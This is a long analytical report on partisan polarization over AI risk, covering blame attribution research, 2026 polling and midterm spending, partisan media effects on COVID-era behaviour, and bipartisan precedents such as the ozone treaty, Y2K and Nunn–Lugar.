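Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, found that supporters of both parties shifted blame in the same direction when they learned the officials' jobs. Learning that one official was federal and another worked for the state could have divided them further, because Republicans and Democrats disagree about how much the federal government should do.

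A party label can help people judge whether they will like a policy, but Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014) argue that it is probably a worse guide to how well someone handled a crisis. They studied blame for the September 11 attacks using officials whom presidents of both parties had nominated at different times, so they could truthfully attach either party's label to the same person.

After an AI incident, people could blame either the federal government or a state government run by the other party, much as they could after Katrina. Republicans ran the federal government in 2026, while most of the leading laboratories were in California, which had a Democratic governor and its own AI safety law. If the Katrina results carry over, people should blame along party lines less when news reports explain who had the power to prevent the incident. But politicians will offer their own explanations.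 After Katrina, national politicians persuaded many people, especially Republicans, that the state had been too slow to ask for help.

### Same facts, different culprits

People may accept bad news about their own party's time in office but blame someone else for it. Bisgaard (2016) found this in *Perceiving the Unobservable*, using monthly surveys of British voters from 2004 to 2010, when Labour was in power. Before the financial crisis, Labour supporters thought the economy was doing much better than Conservatives did. After the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, both groups became gloomier and the gap between them nearly disappeared.

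But Conservatives and Labour supporters moved apart on who was responsible. The survey also asked what affected the British economy most. After the crisis began, Conservatives became more likely to choose the British government, and Labour supporters became less likely to. Bisgaard calls this a "hydraulic" model of bias, because people who can no longer express partisan bias about the facts express it in their view of who is responsible.

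This could reflect honest reasoning, since a Labour supporter who believed the government was competent would have had some reason to think that a collapse had other causes. To test this, Bisgaard had Americans read an invented news article that said the economy was doing either well or badly, and then rate how convincing they found arguments about whether President Obama was responsible. One argument was that a president can easily raise or cut government spending. Democrats found it much more convincing when the article said the economy was doing well, and Republicans when it said the economy was doing badly. The president's power over spending was the same in both versions, so honest reasoning doesn't easily explain the difference.

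Americans reacted to COVID-19 in a similar way. Over one period of the pandemic, Democrats' and Republicans' perceptions of it changed in the same direction, usually by about the same amount. But blame of President Trump, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.044 a week among Democrats and 0.016 among Republicans. At those rates, the gap in blame would grow by 0.28 in ten weeks.

Even if both parties agree that AI is dangerous, they may want different responses to a serious incident because they disagree about who is to blame. Republicans might accept that the danger was real but blame the company or China, while Democrats might blame Trump for resisting regulation.

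### Whom Americans hold responsible for AI

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans to divide the blame for an AI incident among companies, the government and foreign rivals. The closest evidence comes from questions about who should regulate AI and who is doing it well.

Many people already fault the government. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Only 52% of likely voters disapproved in *Trump and AI*, but another 29% were unsure. Even among Republicans in that poll, 42% said Trump put innovation ahead of safety in AI, while 28% said the reverse.

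Even people who are optimistic about AI often say the government has done too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found early in 2026 that 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative held this view, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters polled in May considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. If an incident follows a long period of inaction, these voters have a reason to blame the federal government as well as the company.

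Companies are the obvious culprit when their own agents cause the damage. They don't belong to a party, but they have acquired political connections. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump. Anthropic has fought the Trump administration over military uses of its models. Voters who knew this might judge an accident at OpenAI differently from one at Anthropic, but probably few know it.

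Republicans and Democrats agree most about foreign rivals. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that both parties distrust China to regulate AI, while trust in the United States and the European Union varies by party. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 poll that found little agreement on who should regulate AI. People who disagree about who should prevent an accident will probably also disagree about who failed to prevent it.

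### How a party comes to own an issue

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles a given problem better. The political scientist John Petrocik developed the idea in a 1996 article on presidential elections. Parties earn a reputation by working on a problem for years, usually because the groups that support them care about it. Candidates then try to make voters think about the issues their party owns. On some other issues, such as the economy, a party's reputation depends on recent conditions. Petrocik said the opposition can get a "lease" on these issues when a president does badly.

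Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) found that a party owns an issue because it prioritizes that issue in legislation and spending, not because it gets better results or has more popular policies. Egan also found that parties pay less attention to public opinion on the issues they own. A party that owned AI safety might therefore follow its activists further than most voters want.

NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March which party would do a better job on several issues.

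| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Both about the same | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border security | 26% | 53% | 8% | 13% |
| Crime | 25% | 47% | 14% | 14% |
| The economy | 40% | 40% | 7% | 12% |
| Health care | 48% | 28% | 7% | 17% |
| Artificial intelligence | 19% | 20% | 24% | 33% |

Democrats have led on health care in every NBC poll since 1991, by 6 to 48 points. The lead on the economy has switched between the parties repeatedly. Democrats led by 18 points in January 2008 and Republicans by 21 in September 2023. In March 2026 the parties were tied on the economy and nearly tied on AI, but four-fifths of voters had picked a party on the economy and only 39% had picked one on AI.

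A simple formula shows why ownership makes an issue worth raising. Suppose that a share s of voters decide by one issue, on which a party leads by A points, and the rest decide by everything else, on which it leads by B points. Its overall lead is

M = s·A + (1 − s)·B

If A is 20 and B is 0, raising s from 10% to 30% increases the party's lead from 2 points to 6. The other party does best if s stays low, and calling the danger a hoax is one way to keep voters from thinking about it. But if another incident keeps the danger in the news, the party that dismissed it may fall further behind on the issue, which raises A.

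A party gains from raising an issue only if its lead on that issue is greater than its lead on everything else. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 51% to 39%. If they led by 12 points on everything else and by only 5 on AI, raising AI's weight in voters' choices from 10% to 30% would have cut their overall lead from 11.3 points to 9.9. So a small lead on AI would not have made it a good subject for Democrats unless talking about AI also increased that lead.

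### Which party voters trusted on AI

In spring 2026, neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In an April Fox News poll, 51% of registered voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans gave unusually similar answers on AI regulation, with 22% of each saying she would have done about the same (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The political scientist Matt Levendusky said in a statement that shared concern about AI could benefit whichever party convinced the public that it had the right approach.

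The September polls disagreed with each other:

- A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on AI, as Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on September 15. It was the only good news for Republicans in the poll.
- A survey of 1,074 likely voters on September 16–17 and 20 gave Democrats a "significant advantage", according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.
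- Likely voters also trusted Democrats more on AI in a YouGov poll of September 18–21, as Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, noted.
- In the AP-NORC poll a week later, few adults thought either party had an advantage. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described them as having little confidence in either party to manage AI.

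These polls disagree partly because they offered different answers. NBC let people say "both about the same" or "neither", and 57% did. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll chose a party. People who had no view of the parties' AI policies presumably named the party they usually prefer, since 84% of Republicans chose the Republicans. A poll that pushes people to choose will therefore show something close to the parties' general standing and hide how few people have made up their minds about AI.

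Timing may explain why the Times and Rasmussen polls differ. The Times published its results the day after Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, so it must have conducted most or all of its interviews before the public had heard much about his posts. Rasmussen and YouGov interviewed people afterward. Both also reported on likely voters, who may have been more Democratic than the adults in the AP-NORC poll.

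The Democrats' lead on AI may also have had little to do with AI. In the same week, Rasmussen Reports' *Democrats Maintain Advantage on Taxes* found that voters trusted Democrats more on taxes, an issue Republicans have often treated as their own. Quinnipiac's analyst said that independents were siding with Democrats on AI even though a vast majority of them disapproved of the job Democrats were doing in Congress. The lead is closer to what Petrocik calls a lease than to ownership, and Democrats could lose it if an incident happens while they hold power.

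Democratic politicians behaved as if the issue would help them. Mills and Curi describe an analysis of 21 possible 2028 presidential candidates, commissioned by a group that campaigns for technology regulation. It found that the candidates' mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October. Many of the mentions were about data centers and phones in schools, so they are a poor measure of attention to rogue AI agents.

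Trump dismissed the danger, but on September 29 the White House also announced an accord with technology executives on company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight. The accord let Republicans say they had done something about AI without passing a law. The polls don't show whether voters gave them credit for it.

### Money and results in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, had spent $72.3 million on AI, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). About $27.9 million came from the side that wants lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's power.

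| Network | Main backers | Strategy | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Support candidates in both parties who favor light federal rules that preempt state laws | Lost three competitive races; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Support candidates in both parties who favor binding safety rules | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
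| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Defeat candidates they see as close to the AI industry | All their targets lost |

The last row is less impressive than it looks. The two groups claimed 11 victories between them, but both had targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, there was a 13% chance that all of them would lose. At 90%, the chance rises to 39%. Both figures would be higher if the races moved together, as they do when the whole country swings toward one party. Public First's record has the same problem, because the swing helped its Democrats and hurt its Republicans.

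The spending also did not follow party lines. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. In Michigan, a conservative pro-AI group spent about $1 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Mike Rogers, who lost. Rogers had said in September that AI development must slow down.

Ballot measures are better evidence about AI because they have no party label. Voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centers. Mathis (2026) reported in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* that Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to restrict data center development. But these votes, like the polls on data centers, are weak evidence of how many people fear losing control of AI.

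The exit polls have the same weakness. Gage reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, while Mathis says "AI centers" were a major factor for that 56%. Neither version separates concern about frontier AI from concern about nearby data center construction, or shows which way the issue moved votes. In a June poll that asked people for their two most important issues, only 6% named AI. Attention probably grew over the summer, but it is also much easier to call something a major factor than to rank it above the cost of living.

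To measure how AI as an issue affected the vote, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without AI advertising, or ask the same voters about AI and their vote before and after the campaign. Without such studies, it is reasonable to think that hostility to data centers helped some Democrats, but not that AI explains the result. Franzen saw no single Democratic mandate on AI in a victory spread over such different states and candidates.

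### Should one party own the issue?

Advocates of AI regulation disagree about whether a partisan fight would help them. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry, and to make the industry's money a liability for any politician who takes it. Public First thinks both parties have to take up the issue, in which case neither would own it in Petrocik's sense.

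The case for Democrats owning the issue is that politicians act when they expect to gain votes. Congress did very little about AI while both parties vaguely agreed that it was dangerous. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 71% of people preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. A party that campaigned on AI would have to deliver something, and the other party might shift its position too if it kept losing. On November 11, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centers. That is weak evidence of such a shift because Hawley had been criticizing the AI industry for years.

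However, Democrats can't pass a law without Republican help. Republican voters may also turn against AI rules if they come to see the rules as a Democratic cause, as some evidence suggests happened with climate change.

Bisgaard's work in Denmark suggests that party leaders can change how much their supporters worry about a problem. The center-right government there had not treated the budget deficit as a problem until May 2010, when it proposed spending cuts to contain the public debt. Its supporters soon became more worried about the deficit, and the gap between them and opposition supporters effectively closed. Bisgaard and the political scientist Rune Slothuus found a similar result in an experiment that randomly assigned Danes to see different party messages. If Republicans in the United States respond in the same way, winning over a few of their leaders could change more minds than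 advertising to voters.

The midterms did little to settle the dispute. Most of Public First's Republicans lost, so fewer of them will be there to vote for a bill, but in a year like 2026 they would probably have lost whatever they said about AI. Public First's approach seems better for passing a law in 2027 or 2028, because Democrats now control which bills come to a vote but lack Republican support. Democratic ownership would make more sense for 2029, if Democrats expected to win the presidency and keep Congress. Even then, they would need 60 votes in the Senate or a change in its rules.

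## What partisan media add to a division after a crisis

Partisan media can widen a party gap after a crisis, sometimes without any lead from politicians. Early in the pandemic, the cable news people watched affected how carefully they behaved, but too few Americans watched it for this to explain the whole divide. Nobody seems to have measured how media coverage changed opinion about AI after the Hugging Face breach.

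### What media can do to opinion

Partisan media carry party cues. Most people never read a president's posts, so they learn what the president thinks of a danger from television, a website or a podcast. Media also choose which facts reach which audience, and hosts can take a position before party leaders do, or disagree with them.

Partisan media can divide people through their choice of which facts to report, even when every report is true. Suppose that, in both parties, 60% of people who hear about an AI incident worry about AI, compared with 40% of those who don't. If the news reaches 90% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, then 58% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans will be worried. This 8-point gap appears even though both parties respond to the news in the same way and no leader has said anything.

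In 2024 Fox News spent 60% of its political coverage on Democrats, and MSNBC did the reverse, according to the University of Colorado's *Selling anger* (2025). Fox's coverage of Democrats was also more negative than its coverage of Republicans. Viewers of either network therefore hear a lot about the other party's failings, which helps them assign blame after an incident but not judge how dangerous AI is.

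### Two Fox News hosts and the virus

People choose programs they already agree with, which makes it hard to show that a program changes its viewers. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) largely avoided this problem by comparing two shows with similar audiences. *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* were the most popular opinion programs in the country, ran back to back on Fox News, and had covered similar subjects in similar ways in 2019. Their coverage of COVID-19 differed. Carlson warned from late January 2020 that the virus was a serious threat and blamed China for hiding it. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against Trump.

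In April 2020 the researchers surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or older who watched Fox News. Hannity's viewers said they had started taking precautions four to five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's said three to four days earlier. People may misremember these dates, and the more worried viewers may have preferred Carlson, so the researchers also compared deaths in counties where the two shows had different shares of the audience. Counties where *Hannity*'s popularity relative to *Tucker Carlson Tonight* was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between counties) had 4% more deaths by March 28 and 9% more by April 11. The researchers adjusted for Fox's overall popularity, income, age, health and the 2016 vote, among other things.

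A second method used people's viewing habits. In some places more people happen to have the television on when *Hannity* airs. Where Fox is also popular, more of them end up watching *Hannity*, whatever they think of the host. The researchers predicted each area's *Hannity* viewing from these two facts alone, measuring the first by televisions tuned to other channels and the second by Fox's ratings at other hours. This produced much larger estimates, of 26% more deaths by March 28 and 33% more by April 11.

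The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the March 28 estimates differ by a factor of more than six. Many counties had few or no deaths by then, so a large percentage effect could mean only a small number of deaths. The higher April estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero, and the results became less certain when the researchers left out the five states with the most prominent early outbreaks.

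The timing makes a causal effect more plausible. The two shows differed most in mid-February, their viewers' behavior differed most about two weeks later, and the effects on cases and then deaths followed. After Trump declared a national emergency in mid-March, Hannity began treating the virus as a crisis, and the effect on cases soon started to shrink.

Hannity's change of tone looks like a host following a party cue. Carlson's early warnings contradicted the president, who was still saying in February that the virus was under control. Viewers who took precautions early because of Carlson were following a conservative host over a Republican president. The study compares conservatives with each other, so it doesn't measure the party gap, but it suggests that the gap would have been narrower if more hosts had warned viewers early, as Carlson did.

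Hosts have this influence partly because viewers rely on them for facts. Bursztyn and colleagues offered regular cable viewers a prize for guessing a statistic, such as the number of COVID-19 cases on a certain date, and let them choose a television clip to help. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion show over a news program. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

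### Channel numbers and staying home

People watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable system. These numbers vary from place to place for reasons that appear to have little to do with local politics, so they make Fox News viewing vary somewhat randomly between areas. *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2022) used this variation and location data from about 8 million mobile phones. It found that 10% more Fox viewing in a zip code lowered the share of people who stayed home by 0.76 percentage points. CNN and MSNBC, which supported the lockdowns, may have had a smaller effect in the other direction, but the results were inconclusive.

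In the first version of the study, released under the same title, Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2020) put the reduction at 1.3 points. They also estimated a persuasion rate of 6 to 28 percent, depending on how they measured staying home. This rate is the share of viewers Fox led to go out, among those who would otherwise have stayed home.

Fox's effect was largest in late March and April. By then the White House was recommending distancing, but several Fox hosts still disputed it, and Laura Ingraham was questioning whether it worked as late as April 30. If Fox had only passed on the president's message, its effect should have faded once he endorsed distancing. Some of the division therefore seems to have come from the network itself.

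However, the channel numbers predate 2020, so people in areas where Fox had a low number had probably watched more of it for years. That may have taught them to distrust experts long before the virus arrived. Simonov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this earlier influence from the effect of that spring's broadcasts. The comparison of Hannity and Carlson is less affected by this problem, because both audiences had watched Fox for years.

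Cable news also reaches too few people to account for the whole partisan divide. Fox averaged 3.4 million evening viewers in early 2020, about 1% of the population, though many more people watched occasionally. In *A Partisan Pandemic*, Hegland and Zhang tested whether conservative media use explained the polarization over COVID-19, and their data did not support the idea. This result is compatible with the evidence that Fox changes its viewers' behavior, because most Republicans may get the same cues elsewhere.

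### Politicians and scientists in the news

Mainstream outlets can also spread party cues by quoting politicians more than experts. In *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020) used a computer to count references to politicians and scientists in 6,985 stories about the virus from March to May 2020. Newspapers such as *USA Today* and *The New York Times* mentioned politicians more than scientists after mid-March. ABC, CBS and NBC mentioned the two about equally or mentioned scientists more, depending on the word list used.

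Chinn, Hart and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, found that over decades politicians became steadily more prominent in climate coverage and scientists less so. In COVID-19 coverage, politicians became similarly prominent within about two weeks. Newspaper stories about the virus mentioned politicians 1.59 times on average, compared with 1.33 times in recent stories about global warming.

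Hart and colleagues also compared the words that appeared near mentions of each party. The words differed clearly from the first month onward, which suggests that readers were getting a different message about the disease from each party.

Counting names can't show whether the coverage did any harm. A governor who urges people to wash their hands counts the same as one who mocks the idea, and reporters have good reason to cover the government's actions during an emergency. The data also include no cable news and no measure of readers' opinions, so it is plausible but untested that this coverage helped polarize the public.

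### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a randomized trial of partisan news in late 2020. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022), they recruited roughly 800 people who watched about 14 hours of Fox a week and hardly any CNN. Of these, 92% called themselves Republicans. The researchers chose more than 300 at random, paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly to check that they did. The paid group averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week for a month.

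Even these committed viewers changed their minds about some things. The people paid to watch CNN were about 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to believe that COVID-19 can cause long-term illness, and about 6 points more likely to think other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. They were also less likely to expect violence against the police if Joe Biden won the election.

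Broockman and Kalla's explanation is that networks report what helps their own side and leave out what hurts it. They call this partisan coverage filtering, as they told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. The trial showed that people who get a different selection of news come to hold somewhat different beliefs, even if they distrust the channel. It didn't compare Fox with a neutral source, because CNN filters too.

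The changes did not last. According to The College Fix's *Study seeks to show Fox News hides facts from viewers*, Broockman said that participants went back to Fox, and to their earlier beliefs, once the payments stopped. Because they resumed watching Fox, the trial can't show how long the changes would have lasted otherwise. Other experiments suggest that persuasion can outlast the message. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that the effect of reading a newspaper opinion piece fell by about half in ten days and then held steady for the rest of a month. A partisan network broadcasts every day, so its regular viewers don't go that long without new messages.

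### Social media feeds

Experiments on social media seem to contradict each other. For three months around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta changed what tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In another, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change measurably affected polarization.

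Later trials on X did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms down or up in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party about 2 degrees warmer on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, and people who saw more rated it about 2 degrees colder.

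Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users toward more conservative positions on several questions, but switching the other way did not move users back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party.

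These results are easier to reconcile because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes the algorithm but not the hostile posts, and on Facebook it showed people more political content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts directly. The asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found may also explain the null results from 2020, when researchers removed the algorithm for people who had already used it for years.

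The 2020 experiments could also have missed effects as small as those on X. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a shift of 2 degrees is 0.1 standard deviations.

None of these trials can show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once, because a user given a calmer feed still has the same friends and politicians, who are reacting to the ordinary feed. The trials also measured general political attitudes during election campaigns, not belief in a new danger. People have less settled opinions about a new danger and might be easier to persuade.

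### The "psyop" account of the AI warnings

Conservative media were circulating the idea that the September warnings were a political operation before Trump called the danger of AI a hoax. The idea's best-known source was *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four technology investors, including Trump's adviser David Sacks. The show was already skeptical in the summer. According to its summary of the August 21 episode, co-host Chamath Palihapitiya questioned the "AI doom narrative", while co-host David Friedberg discussed AI safety and transparency.

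After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, the hosts spent much of their next episode on the alarm that followed. Basu reported that they suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks had earlier described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Three days after the episode, Trump published his posts and phoned in to the podcast's conference, where the crowd cheered him.

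This sequence suggests that the podcast's argument influenced the president, and not only the other way around. But *All-In* has close ties to the administration. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) notes that Friedberg sits with Sacks on the president's science council, and that Palihapitiya was a rumored candidate for AI czar. Because some of the hosts also advise the president, it is hard to say whether they are creating a party cue or relaying one. The fourth host, Jason Calacanis, often criticizes Trump on other subjects.

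Some conservative websites took a similar line:

- On September 10, Townhall published Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, whose headline called the story "a lot more complicated". The site tagged it with "AI fearmongering" and "Bernie Sanders".
- On September 15, the day after Trump's posts, PJ Media published Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, which put "AI doomerism" alongside the ambitions of California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom.

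On the left, Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* treated the same resignation as a reason to ask how dangerous AI is. These are only a few headlines, and Townhall and PJ Media belong to the same company. They show that people who looked for the partisan reading could find it, but not how common it was.

### What content analyses show

No systematic study appears to exist of how partisan outlets covered the breach or the September warnings. Older studies show that outlets on the left and right already wrote about AI differently. PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* describes research that found liberal-leaning outlets more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones in articles from May 2019 to May 2021. The researchers scored the emotional tone of more than 7,500 articles, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk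 about AI* (2023).

Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew's 2021 poll, the opposite of what the coverage's tone would predict, so readers did not simply absorb it. The articles also predate ChatGPT, and many used "algorithm" to describe systems quite unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Both sides may call AI dangerous but mean different dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which compared coverage in six countries, found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets emphasized different risks and described them in politicized language. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, identifies "red-techno scares" in Fox News's discussion of AI risk. A viewer who has learned to fear that AI will censor conservatives might want to restrain AI companies, but might also be suspicious when they ask for safety rules.

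### Skeptics of AI on the right

Conservative audiences could also hear the warnings from people they trusted. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the podcast *War Room*, had signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit developing superintelligence. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (Roytburg, 2026) described Bannon and Bernie Sanders as uniting against AI just as Trump embraced it. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, called the AI labs' proposals to regulate themselves a "Trojan horse" for capturing their regulators.

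Like Carlson in early 2020, Bannon is a popular conservative host who took a danger more seriously than Trump did. Carlson's viewers seem to have listened to him. Trump was already playing down Covid in February 2020, but Carlson blamed China for it, so his viewers could share his worry without siding against Trump. In September 2026, by contrast, Trump directly and repeatedly attacked the warnings about AI, so a *War Room* listener who worried about AI had to knowingly disagree with him.

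Researchers will find it hard to measure the influence of Bannon or *All-In* the way they measured Carlson's, because podcasts have no channel numbers, fixed broadcast times or local ratings. They could instead run a trial that pays regular listeners of one show to switch to the other, as Broockman and Kalla did with cable news.

The party gap on strong concern about AI was already 21 points in Quinnipiac's March poll, so the "psyop" account came too late to explain most of it. The account could still affect what happens after the next incident. Basu reports that people inside the AI laboratories fear that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. If that happened, conservative outlets would have a ready explanation for any new warning before their audiences had heard the facts.

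## Technological risks on which the parties kept agreeing

In March 1988, a few months before global warming became front-page news, the Senate voted unanimously to protect the ozone layer. The ozone layer mostly did not divide the parties, although global warming later did. Both parties have also kept supporting action against other technological dangers, though no single cause seems to explain every case.

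### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules.

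The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Satellite maps shown on television made the loss visible as a "hole." Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in September 1987, before scientists had proved what caused the hole. Researchers announced the main results from flights through it about two weeks later.

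CFC producers had disputed the science for years. The largest, DuPont, accepted international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. It also preferred a treaty to purely American rules, which would have left foreign rivals free to keep producing. But DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until after the Senate had voted, so the industry had only partly consented when politicians acted.

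President Reagan generally disliked regulation, and his more conservative advisers opposed the treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), an analysis by Reagan's own economists helped settle the argument by showing that doing nothing would cost far more than banning the main chemical. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). In his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan pointed out that the treaty would take effect only if at least 11 nations, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, ratified it. American companies therefore did not have to fear being the only ones bound by it.

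Because Reagan supported the treaty, conservatives could not easily dismiss protecting the ozone layer as a Democratic cause. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, Representatives Tom DeLay and John Doolittle did propose bills to undo the CFC ban, but the bills failed. By then companies had invested heavily in substitutes and had little reason to want the old chemicals back.

In 2022 the Senate ratified an amendment to the same treaty by 69 votes to 27. The amendment covered hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. They do not harm ozone, but they warm the planet. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they already made the next generation of substitutes. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs* described the result as broad bipartisan support, but only 21 Republicans voted in favor, and all 27 votes against came from Republicans. The remedy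 was as cheap as in 1988 and industry was more willing, so the link to climate change may explain why the vote was not unanimous. But the parties had also moved apart on almost every other issue since 1988.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000, they would read the year as 1900. Engineers feared failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and the parties hardly argued about whether the problem was real.

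In 1998 the Senate set up a special committee on the Year 2000 computer problem, chaired by Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, with Chris Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as his deputy. The same year Congress passed a law, with almost no opposition, that encouraged companies to share information about failures and repairs. Stephen Horn, a California Republican, gave federal agencies letter grades for their progress, many of them poor. The grades embarrassed the Clinton administration but pushed it to go faster. Neither party had anything to gain from saying that the problem was imaginary.

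The deadline probably helped keep the parties in agreement, because a politician who called the problem a hoax in 1998 would have faced a public test within two years. Nearly everyone also depended on the same banks and power companies, so neither party's voters could expect to be spared if those failed.

The parties did divide over who should pay. Technology companies wanted protection from lawsuits, most Republicans supported them, and most Democrats sided with consumers and trial lawyers. In May 1999 the House passed a bill limiting liability by only 236 votes to 190, and the White House threatened a veto. Negotiators then softened the bill, and the final version made most plaintiffs wait up to 90 days while the company tried to fix the fault, and capped punitive damages for small businesses. It passed the House by 404 to 24 and the Senate by 81 to 18. The dispute over liability never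 spread to whether computers would fail, perhaps because it lasted only a few months and the repairs went ahead regardless.

Few serious failures occurred, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented more or the danger was always small. An AI risk that never materializes would leave the same doubt. Frontier AI also has no fixed date on which skeptics would be proved wrong.

### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

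By the fall of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with about 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Representative Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $1 billion on aid to the Soviets. The American economy was weak and few members of Congress wanted to defend aid to an old enemy, so the plan failed within weeks.

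Nunn tried again with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Their version cut the money for transporting, storing and destroying weapons to $400 million and took it from the existing defense budget. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 in late November, and President George H. W. Bush, who had shown little enthusiasm for it, signed it in December. Over the next two decades, the Nunn–Lugar program helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

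Both versions addressed the same danger, so the change of remedy seems to have mattered, much as research on solution aversion would predict. But Lugar's support and briefings by outside experts came at the same time and could also explain the difference. Later Congresses still argued over the program. In the 1990s, House Republicans objected to spending its money on housing for former Soviet officers and on converting arms factories, the parts that looked most like foreign aid.

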